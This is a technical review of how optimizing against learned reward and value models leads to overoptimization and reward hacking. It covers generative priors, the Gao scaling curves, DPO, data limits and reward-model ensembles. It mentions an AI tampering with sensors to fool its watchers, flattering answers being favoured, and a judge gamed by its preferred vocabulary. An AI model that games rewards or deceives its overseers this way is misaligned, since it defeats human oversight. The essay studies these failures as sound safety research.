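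But the agent can end up making fake diamonds without looking for fakes. If fakes are easier to make than real diamonds, a plan to produce them may look to the agent like an efficient way to get diamonds. The agent may also encounter kinds of fake after training that were impossible in its training environment, so it never had a chance to learn to reject them.

The evidence about human perception suggests that an evaluator can have exploitable errors and still work well in daily life. People mostly avoid situations that would corrupt their judgement, and they don't consider every possible plan. This comparison supports the sceptics if AI systems plan in a similar way and search about as hard as people do, but it is much weaker evidence about a system that compares billions of options.

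It may be enough that selecting strongly for a proxy also selects reasonably strongly for true value, even if the proxy couldn't withstand someone trying to lower true value. An earlier section showed that proxies with light-tailed, independent errors meet this weaker standard. The difference between the two standards shrinks when the proxy and true value compete for the same resources, because raising the proxy score then lowers true value.

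The Go results suggest that even the weaker standard should apply to the search a system will actually run. Nine rounds of training protected KataGo well against the attackers it had trained against, but much less well against new ones. Similarly, a value model trained alongside one planner may have few errors that this planner can find. If developers later give the system a more powerful planner or move it to an unfamiliar environment, its earlier record is much weaker evidence of its reliability, even if nobody is trying to attack it.

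## Whether a generative model keeps the search realistic

If a value model makes its worst errors on strange options, one remedy is to penalize strangeness. A generative model learns to produce new examples like its training data, such as photographs or human writing, and it can often estimate how probable a given example is. When a search uses such a model as a generative prior, an option needs both a high score and a reasonable chance of appearing among ordinary options. Static with a high "dog" score then loses to a realistic picture of a dog with a slightly lower score, because photographs almost never look like static.

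### Adding the prior to the score

The tilted distribution from the first section already combines the two. Let the base distribution $Q$ be the generative model. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log P_\beta(x) = \log Q(x) + \frac{U(x)}{\beta} - \log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every option, so the ranking depends on the log prior plus $U/\beta$. An option $b$ overtakes an option $g$ when

$$U(b) - U(g) > \beta \log \frac{Q(g)}{Q(b)}.$$

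Because of the logarithm, a modest lead in score can make up for extreme rarity. Suppose every ordinary option has the same score, and the search can also reach an exploit, an option that scores highly only because of an error. The table shows how many more points than the others the exploit needs for the tilted distribution to pick it half the time.

| Exploit's probability under the prior | Lead needed at $\beta = 1$ | Lead needed at $\beta = 0.1$ |
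|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 in $10^{12}$ | 27.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 in $10^{30}$ | 69 | 6.9 |
| 1 in $10^{100}$ | 230 | 23 |

Nobody would ever see a one-in-$10^{30}$ exploit by sampling from the prior, but at $\beta = 0.1$ a seven-point lead is enough to make it the most likely result.

A prior does give a guarantee if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $R$. In that case $Z$ is at least $e^{U_{\min}/\beta}$, so no option becomes more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the prior. This is the quantilizer's bound with $e^{R/\beta}$ in place of $1/q$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is about 148, and it grows without limit as $R$ does.

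It also matters whether a system samples from $P_\beta$ or searches for the single option with the highest total. Every extra word makes a text less probable, so a search for the highest total can favour short or repetitive writing. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* notes that a language model's single most likely output is often poor. Sampling avoids this because the many typical texts are together far more probable than the single most likely one.

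### The argument from generated faces

Grace uses generated faces to argue that learned values may be less fragile than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, so by his reasoning faces are fragile too. But a network that learns from photographs doesn't leave out noses. Grace shows eight unselected faces from the website This Person Does Not Exist and reports that almost none of the site's faces look blatantly abnormal, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. She compares leaving boredom out of a list of human values to a child forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory.

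Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answer that the generated faces only show that AI can produce good samples from a distribution it has seen. A system meant to outperform people has no examples of such performance to copy. The obvious way to go further is to search for the image that a face-recognition network rates highest, but they say that image is not a face.

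This reply, like the reply to Grace in an earlier section, depends on errors that are small in familiar situations and large in some others. In its main example, an AI tampers with sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching, and this scores highly on the objective.

The two sides are discussing different parts of the formula. Grace's evidence, which concerns $Q$, shows that a network can learn a complicated concept, including details nobody specified, but we can infer little from it about the maximum of $U$. Jenner and Treutlein are right about that, but their claim about the highest-rated image is too general. Maximizing a score can produce recognizable pictures, as it does with the adversarially trained classifiers and Direct Ascent Synthesis described earlier. Neither side's example covers a search that uses a generator and a score together.

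### Plug-and-play networks

The three researchers who made the fooling images tried such a search with two colleagues. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, started from Bayes' rule, which gives the distribution of images $x$ that belong to a class $c$:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x).$$

This is the tilted distribution with $U = \log p(c \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1$. Their search takes steps of the form

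$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t) + \text{noise}.$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the picture towards typical images of any kind, the $\epsilon_2$ term raises the classifier's confidence, and the noise adds variety. Setting $\epsilon_1 = 0$ and removing the noise leaves the unconstrained search that produces fooling images.

To estimate the gradient of the prior, the researchers trained a network to remove noise from images. If $R(x)$ is the network's cleaned-up version of $x$, then for a small amount of noise with variance $\sigma^2$,

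$$\nabla \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The correction that the network makes therefore points towards more probable images.

This worked badly on raw pixels, where the network modelled images poorly and the search moved slowly. The better versions search over codes, which are lists of numbers that a generator network turns into pictures. An earlier method of this kind, with only a crude prior on the codes, produced realistic pictures that were nearly all alike. Its pictures of cardoons, a thistle-like plant, were close-ups against a green background, much like the photographs the classifier scored highest. A learned prior on the codes made the pictures more varied, and many looked nearly photographic. The method with the learned prior worked for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Nguyen and colleagues assessed variety partly by eye, from samples the classifier had rated at 97%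 or higher. They found that too strong a prior made the pictures generic.

The researchers could replace the classifier without retraining the generator. With a classifier of places, the search produced realistic alleys and hotel rooms, although neither was a category in the generator's training data. With a network that writes captions, the search could produce a red car or a blue one on request, but picture quality was lower. It failed on "people" and "giraffe", which were not training categories either. It also produced fooling images again, which people could not recognize even though their captions scored highly.

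The generator never changed, so the return of fooling images suggests that the quality of the score still matters. The researchers suspect that the captioning network is easy to fool and that the gradients from 10 to 15 words can conflict.

The size of the possible error may also have contributed. A log probability can't rise above zero, which limits how much a fooling image can gain over a real photograph. In the earlier experiments on fooling images, the classifier's median confidence on photographs it classified correctly was 86.7%, so an image with 99.99% gains only 0.14 nats over a typical photograph, and even a weak prior can cancel that. For a caption, the log probabilities of the words add up. If each word in a 12-word caption has a probability of 30% for a real photograph, the total is −14.4, so a fooling image could gain up to 14.4 nats.

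Another experiment used a unit inside the classifier that earlier researchers had identified as a face detector. A search for pictures that activate it returned human faces, dog faces, and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house or something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. The prior kept the search from returning static, but it couldn't make the unit respond only to faces. Nobody had trained that unit to detect faces, so this is weak evidence about a model that was trained to do so.

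### Raising the weight on the score

Diffusion models, a widely used kind of image generator, are based on the same denoising idea. Engineers train a network to remove noise at many different levels. To make a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it little by little. In classifier guidance, each step also moves the picture in the direction that raises a classifier's log probability for the chosen class, multiplied by a guidance weight $w$. The intended result is roughly

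$$P(x) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^w,$$

so $w$ plays the part of $1/\beta$.

A higher weight produces clearer examples of the class but less variety. Suppose a classifier gives a 99% probability of "dog" to a picture of a dog facing the camera, and 90% to an equally common picture of a dog half hidden in grass. At $w = 1$, the first picture is 1.1 times as likely to be generated as the second. At $w = 10$ it is 2.6 times as likely. At $w = 50$ it is about 117 times as likely, so the half-hidden dogs nearly disappear from the output even though their pictures are equally valid examples of the class.

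As the weight $w$ rises, realism can improve at first because unclear pictures drop out. At very high weights, the classifier's errors start to outweigh the prior. The fooling image that gained 0.14 nats over a typical photograph at $w = 1$ gains about 14 nats at $w = 100$, enough to score higher than the photograph even if the prior makes it a million times less likely.

Engineers can also fine-tune an image generator on a learned reward, such as a network's prediction of which pictures people will like. Unlike guidance, which leaves the generator unchanged and so applies the original prior at every step, fine-tuning changes the generator itself. It preserves the prior only if engineers stop early or penalize divergence from a frozen copy. Otherwise, the generator would earn the most reward by producing the highest-scoring picture for each prompt every time.

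A loss of variety therefore doesn't prove that the reward is wrong. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* points out that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead to a language model that always gives the same top answer, which people wouldn't want. A loss of quality while the reward keeps rising does show that the reward is wrong, because an accurate reward would have fallen too. Fine-tuning experiments need to measure variety and quality separately, and to measure quality with something other than the reward used in training.

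A simple formula shows when more pressure stops helping. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$. As $\lambda$ increases, $\log P_\beta(x)$ changes at the rate $U(x) - \mathbb{E}[U]$, so

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{P_\beta}[V] = \mathrm{Cov}_{P_\beta}(U, V).$$

Tuning raises true value as long as the score and true value are positively correlated among the options the system currently favours. A test on the original generator's output measures this correlation only at the start of tuning, so anyone deciding whether to tune further has to collect new judgements on the tuned system's output.

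*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also describes training on human feedback as exponential tilting. In Gans's model, tilting improves results when the objective is stable and matches true quality, but it can amplify the error when the learned reward is misaligned with quality. Gans adds that even with a good reward, an AI model concentrated on one fixed set of preferences is less flexible when users want different things.

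### Penalized training as Bayesian updating

For a language model, the generative prior is the model before fine-tuning. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the tilted distribution as this prior updated on the reward. KL-penalized training then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a distribution by adjusting a simpler one to minimize the divergence between them. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for whole sequences of states, so the equivalence also applies to agents that act over many steps.

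This interpretation usefully separates two ways to fail. The target distribution may be wrong because the reward doesn't capture what people want, or the target may be right but training may not reach it. Engineers can also reach a target without reinforcement learning. For example, if a chatbot must never curse, they can discard every answer that contains a curse and sample again, which leaves the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged.

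The paper argues that the KL term is mainly responsible for keeping text fluent and varied. Reinforcement learning without it has led to degenerate text in translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks, while methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work well.

Although the process can be described as Bayesian, its conclusions are only as reliable as the evidence. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of good answers and 1% of bad ones. Its approval should multiply the odds that an answer is good by 90. A higher score should raise the odds further only if the evaluator makes fewer mistakes at higher scores. But the factor $e^{U/\beta}$ keeps growing with the score even when this condition fails, as it does for exploits. The prior doesn't correct this, because it measures how common an answer is, not how good it is.

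*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a set level. For the same divergence, training with a penalty yields more proxy reward but no more true reward.

The Bayesian interpretation also gives engineers little help in choosing $\beta$, as the paper that proposed it acknowledges. The paper reports, without explaining why, that the average reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. This pattern seems easier to explain. If base scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, tilting raises the average by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and the divergence to $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. Training that stayed close to the tilted distributions would therefore produce the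 observed pattern.

### What a prior cannot exclude

A prior penalizes untried good ideas as heavily as it penalizes exploits. If a brilliant plan and a disastrous one both have a prior probability of one in $10^{30}$ and the same score, the tilted distribution makes them equally likely. A $\beta$ small enough to allow the brilliant plan also allows the disastrous one, and a larger $\beta$ excludes both. Faces are an easy case because people want generated faces to look ordinary.

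The plug-and-play results are mixed evidence on how far a generator can go beyond its training examples. The generator succeeded with alleys and hotel rooms, perhaps because they consist of walls, doors and furniture that appear in many photographs, but it failed on giraffes. A cleaner test would be to remove every picture with a face from a generator's training data and then guide the generator towards faces.

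Language models also produce offensive, biased and dishonest text, because their training data contains it. If one in 20 answers from the prior flatters the user, flattering answers need to score only about $3\beta$ points higher than the others to make up half of all answers. The prior therefore gives little protection against common human faults, and a reward model trained on people's choices may well favour some of them.

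A learned prior also has errors. As described earlier, Cohen and colleagues object to imitation because a careful imitator gives some probability to things people would never do. If people would take an action once in $10^{30}$ cases and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, the lead the action needs at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 6.9 points to 1.4.

A search can also give a generator codes unlike any it saw in training. Nguyen and colleagues found that their networks tended to turn unrealistic codes into realistic pictures, even without being trained on codes with added noise. They offer several possible reasons, but nobody designed the networks to do this, so relying on it in another system would be risky.

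The sensor example from Jenner and Treutlein also raises the problem of what the generative model should describe. A model of camera images gives a faked picture of a quiet room the same probability as a genuine one, because the pictures are identical. It may give the fake a higher probability than an honest picture of an emergency, since emergencies are rare. A model of human actions would do better here, because people seldom tamper with the cameras that monitor their work, but it would also penalize any useful action that people seldom take.

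## What happens when language models are optimized against reward models

To find where a real reward model stops being a useful guide, researchers need to measure true value at every level of optimization pressure. Before 2022, they had often seen language models get worse under heavy optimization, but collecting enough human judgements to measure this carefully was too expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a second reward model in place of human judges.

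### A reward model in place of human judges

The researchers' gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the project behind InstructGPT, one of OpenAI's first models trained to follow instructions. They kept it fixed throughout the experiment and treated its score as the true value of an answer. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10% for testing.

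They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. In most experiments, they optimized a model with 1.2 billion parameters that had already learned to imitate human-written answers.

### A curve with a peak

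The proxy score kept rising as optimization continued, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with two formulas. Let $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The average gold score is then

$$G(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

for best-of-n, and

$$G(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each method and for different proxies. A larger $a$ means faster early gains, and a larger $b$ means an earlier and steeper decline. The second formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails very close to the starting point.

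Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The table shows an example curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not fitted values.

| Draws ($n$) | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
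| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first ten draws produce most of the gain. The curve is nearly flat around its peak at 147 draws, then declines slowly. It is a third below its peak at 60,000 draws and returns to the level of the unoptimized model at 24 million.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a height of $a^2/4b$, and returns to zero at four times the peak's divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Both curves decline gradually, unlike the sudden jump in the first section's example with 10,000 options.

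Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to types of Goodhart's law. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and they attribute the gap between its slope and $a$ to regressional Goodhart, in which optimization selects partly for random error. Independent, normally distributed error can't make the gold score fall, so they attribute the decline, and most of $b$, to extremal Goodhart.

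The researchers suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. This is a plausible explanation of the curves, but they did not examine which errors caused the decline.

### Larger reward models and more data

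Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ fitted every size, and only $b$ fell as the proxy grew. Halving $b$ in the example above would double the height of the peak and move it to 16 nats, where the original curve had already returned to zero.

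More comparisons also improved the gold score and weakened overoptimization, though the pattern was less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Repeating the same comparisons did not help much. The average test loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different ones.

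In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger, more capable model did not exploit the proxy faster than a smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter model started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. However, they tested only these two sizes.

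### What the KL penalty changed

The main reinforcement learning experiments had no explicit KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the model reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty only made the model stop diverging sooner, so it affected the gold score much as ending training early would.

This fits the properties of the tilted distribution, which maximizes the proxy score for a given divergence but guarantees nothing about the gold score.

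The researchers warn that the result may depend on the training settings. Their training algorithm also limits how far the model moves from its own recent versions, which indirectly slows its drift from the starting model. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers do not know why.

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model periodically. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning becomes

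$$G(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k).$$

By this formula, ten rounds could reach ten times the best score of a single round. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up from round to round, so that every round is as productive as the first. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds and did not test it.

### Training without a separate reward model

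Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's choices. The best-known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the tilted distribution and solves for the score:

$$U(x) = \beta \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Any policy $P$ therefore implies a reward model. The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two of them. Training adjusts the policy until the implied scores predict which answers people preferred. The policy doesn't generate new answers during training, so it can't find one that a separate reward model overrates.

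Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the rise and fall when they tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven settings of $\beta$. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

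Performance first rose with divergence and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. With a weak constraint on divergence, most of the largest models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. They had not yet trained on any comparison twice, so memorizing repeated examples can't explain the decline.

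The smallest models declined almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all with IPO. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward model on comparisons had almost no relation to the quality of the summaries. This is a problem for developers, who often judge reward models by this accuracy.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of constraints. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting model gives each the same probability. The data contain one judgement that A is better than B and another that B is better than A. DPO fits these data best whenever the policy gives A and B equal probability. The policy could give them 50% each, or it could give them 0.1% each and put the other 99.8% on C, which nobody has judged.

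Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on an artificial task with a single comparison, and all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. This shows that the training objectives allow such shifts, but it is weaker evidence that the shifts caused the decline in the language models. Correcting for summary length, a known weakness of DPO, did not eliminate the decline.

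### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helps but gave no formula for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, proposes one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats on divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The formula comes from a simplified model of answers. Each possible answer has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each is a suitable response to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy knows nothing about true value. The theorem then limits the average gain of any policy to

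$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The divergence sets the first limit. Moving at most $K$ nats away from a normal distribution can raise its average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the same as the gain from tilting in the previous section.

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so the expected value of each of the others is the average. The policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of about $2pM$ answers. The best of $m$ independent normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean, and setting $m = 2pM$ gives the bound.

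Suppose $M = 300{,}000$ and every answer suits every prompt, so $p = 1$. The data can then support at most 13.3 nats of useful optimization. If only one answer in 1,000 suits a given prompt, the limit falls to 6.4 nats. Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. In best-of-n, the number of useful draws can therefore grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

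The researchers also show that a dataset can get close to the limit by comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which is enough to rank them all. This guarantees useful optimization up to a divergence on the order of $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ nats, or 6.7 in the example with $p = 1$. The theoretical limit for any dataset is about twice that.

The theorem explains why gains stop, but not why true value falls afterwards. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true value given the data. Any policy's expected proxy score therefore equals its expected true value, so optimizing harder can't lower expected true value. Smith and Winkler proposed essentially the same scoring method as a remedy for the optimizer's curse. A decline must come from a reward model that uses the data less well than the ideal proxy does.

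To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward model and Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion as proxies. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons to 300,000, with the largest containing 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, they measured the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 draws.

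For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. For the larger proxies, it explained between 97% and 99%. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, it still explained around 95% or 96%. Replacing best-of-n with tilting made little difference.

This is good evidence that returns to data diminish quickly. If gains were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase them by about 40%. Increasing them by another 40% would take roughly 60 billion comparisons.

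The evidence for the exact formula is weaker. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The experiment tested only how the peak depends on data, not the rule that the smaller of $\log M$ and $K$ sets the limit. With 8,192 draws the divergence is at most about 8 nats, so the experiment could not have detected a peak beyond that.

The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, which made the dataset more varied as well as larger. The test answers were all newly generated, but in the theory, all gains come from answers that appear in the comparisons. The theory can apply only if its "answers" stand for broader kinds of answer that recur across prompts, and it doesn't explain how a neural network recognizes those kinds.

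### Why the curve need not turn down

An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a rise and fall. Suppose we rank all possible answers by proxy score, from $u = 0$ for the lowest to $u = 1$ for the highest, and let $V(u)$ be the average true value at each rank. The rank that best-of-n selects has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the expected true value is

$$\int_0^1 V(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

If $V(u) = u^k$, this equals $n/(n+k)$, which makes examples easy to calculate:

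| True value at rank $u$ | $n = 1$ | $n = 5$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 60{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| $u - u^{20}$ | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| $1 - u + u^{20}$ | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| $1 - u$ | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| $u - u^{20} + u^{1000}$ | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.98 |

The first four rows match the four patterns that Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. True value can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They predict the pattern from the slope of $V(u)$ at the bottom and top of the ranking. For example, if true value increases with rank at the bottom but decreases at the top, best-of-n first helps and then hurts.

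The last row is a counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' claim that the curve can turn at most once for any bounded true value. In that row, $V(u)$ slopes upwards at both ends, so the average should rise steadily under their rule, but it rises, falls and rises again. Their claim does hold if $V(u)$ changes direction at most once along the ranking.

This also limits what a developer can learn from a curve that is still rising. Best-of-1,000 sampling rarely finds answers that the reward model would score in the top one in a million, so its results are almost no evidence of how good those answers are. If they are much worse than the rest, stronger search could still lead to bad answers after a long period of improvement.

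In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy equal to the gold score for most of 60,000 answers but reversed the relation among those with the highest proxy scores. As n increased, the gold score of the answers chosen by best-of-n rose and then fell, even when the proxy and gold score disagreed on only the top 5%. This shows that a small disagreement can cause a decline, but because the researchers built the error into the proxy, it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

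A score can also rise while true performance stays the same. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automated judge checked the explanations given for reported defects. A revised prompt that used the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. This was a single prompt change, so it doesn't show what further optimization would have done.

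### The gold model is also a proxy

A gold model makes these experiments practical, but it also makes errors. Gao and colleagues list answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the system answered "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it described a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it described a pothole, which scored 0.55. The pothole scored higher than the sponge, which is the usual answer, so the experiment counted the change as an improvement. The scores for a single question also don't follow the smooth average curve.

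Any difference between the gold model and what people want is a second source of overoptimization. This design can't detect it, so true value may start to fall before the gold score does. Gao and colleagues also worry that reward models may be correlated with one another, which would make a proxy match a gold model more closely than it matches what people want. Their gold and proxy models had the same basic design. Aouad and colleagues used different model families and a much larger gold model, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

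Other measures of quality show a similar pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured the share of correct answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Under ordinary best-of-n, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of draws increased. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on a reward model, so a flawed gold model can't explain the decline. Experiments by Rafailov and colleagues that used GPT-4 as the judge also showed a similar pattern, though GPT-4 may have biases of its own.

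There is less evidence from people. Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier user studies of overoptimization, but Aouad and colleagues leave both human preferences and training a policy to future work. Aouad and colleagues' formula for the amount of data may not apply unchanged when people supply the comparisons, since people are less consistent than a fixed reward model.

The measured declines are also mostly losses of quality. A model that has lost a third of its improvement still writes better answers, on average, than it did before optimization. The formula for best-of-n predicts an unlimited loss as $d$ grows, but that is an extrapolation. Best-of-n can return only answers that the starting model might have written, so its results can't be worse than the worst of those answers.

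These experiments support the premises that learned value models overrate some bad options and that ordinary search methods can find them. They don't test whether acting on those options would cause great and lasting harm, because the options were answers to prompts and summaries of Reddit posts. Mild results here also don't show that the same errors would be mild in a system with more power to act. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not apply to systems that can.

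## Whether cautious optimization works in experiments

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty helped little more than stopping optimization early. Researchers have since tried more targeted kinds of caution. Some lower an answer's score when several reward models disagree about it, some penalize unfamiliar options far more heavily, and some retrain the value model on its own mistakes.

### Several reward models instead of one

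If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, other models trained separately may not, so disagreement among them is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the same kind of experiment as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained five proxies on the same labels, changing only the random seed. In a second version, they flipped a quarter of the labels because human annotators typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time.

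They combined the five scores $U_1, \dots, U_5$ in three ways: the average $\bar U$, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$\bar U(x) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big(U_i(x) - \bar U(x)\big)^2.$$

With proxies of 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 draws, optimizing the lowest score or using the disagreement penalty did not lead to overoptimization, even with noisy labels. Optimizing the plain average did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single proxy when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

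Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious scores reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot.

The cautious methods' win rates look more impressive than their answers. With noisy labels, these methods beat a single proxy on about 58% of prompts under best-of-n and 62% to 63% under reinforcement learning. Plain averaging beat it on 58% and 60%, though it needed a KL penalty ten times larger in reinforcement learning. When the researchers asked for the airport closest to Seattle, all four cautious systems named the same airport but put it 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away, so at least three of them got the distance wrong.

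### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning, like those of Coste and colleagues, with ensembles whose members also differ in pretraining.

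For each task, the 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but they often favored different outputs when a search used them to choose the best one. When picking the best of 16 summaries, two of the largest models made the same choice only 40% of the time if their pretraining differed, compared with 57% if they shared it.

Ensembles of more varied reward models did better. With best-of-64 sampling, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the unoptimized system's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model trained on the same preferences. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

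Reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models still led to overoptimization. As the KL coefficient dropped from 0.1 to 0.01, the reward-model judge's average score for summaries fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with the more varied ensemble. PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, detected more overoptimization than this judge did.

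Eisenstein and colleagues also found that optimization changed the systems' writing in ways that every member of the ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, compared with about half of the assistant's answers after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. Training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

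A simple model explains why an ensemble can't catch such errors. Write member $i$'s score as

$$U_i(x) = V(x) + b(x) + e_i(x),$$

where $b$ is an error that all members share and $e_i$ is member $i$'s own. Averaging shrinks the individual errors and leaves $b$ as it was. Disagreement depends only on the $e_i$, so it contains no information about $b$ either. Suppose all members overrate an answer by 3 points, and their own errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of five scores is on average 0.58 points below the mean, which still leaves the answer overrated by 2.4. An honest answer with the same amount of disagreement also loses 0.58 points, so the correction doesn't even change their order.

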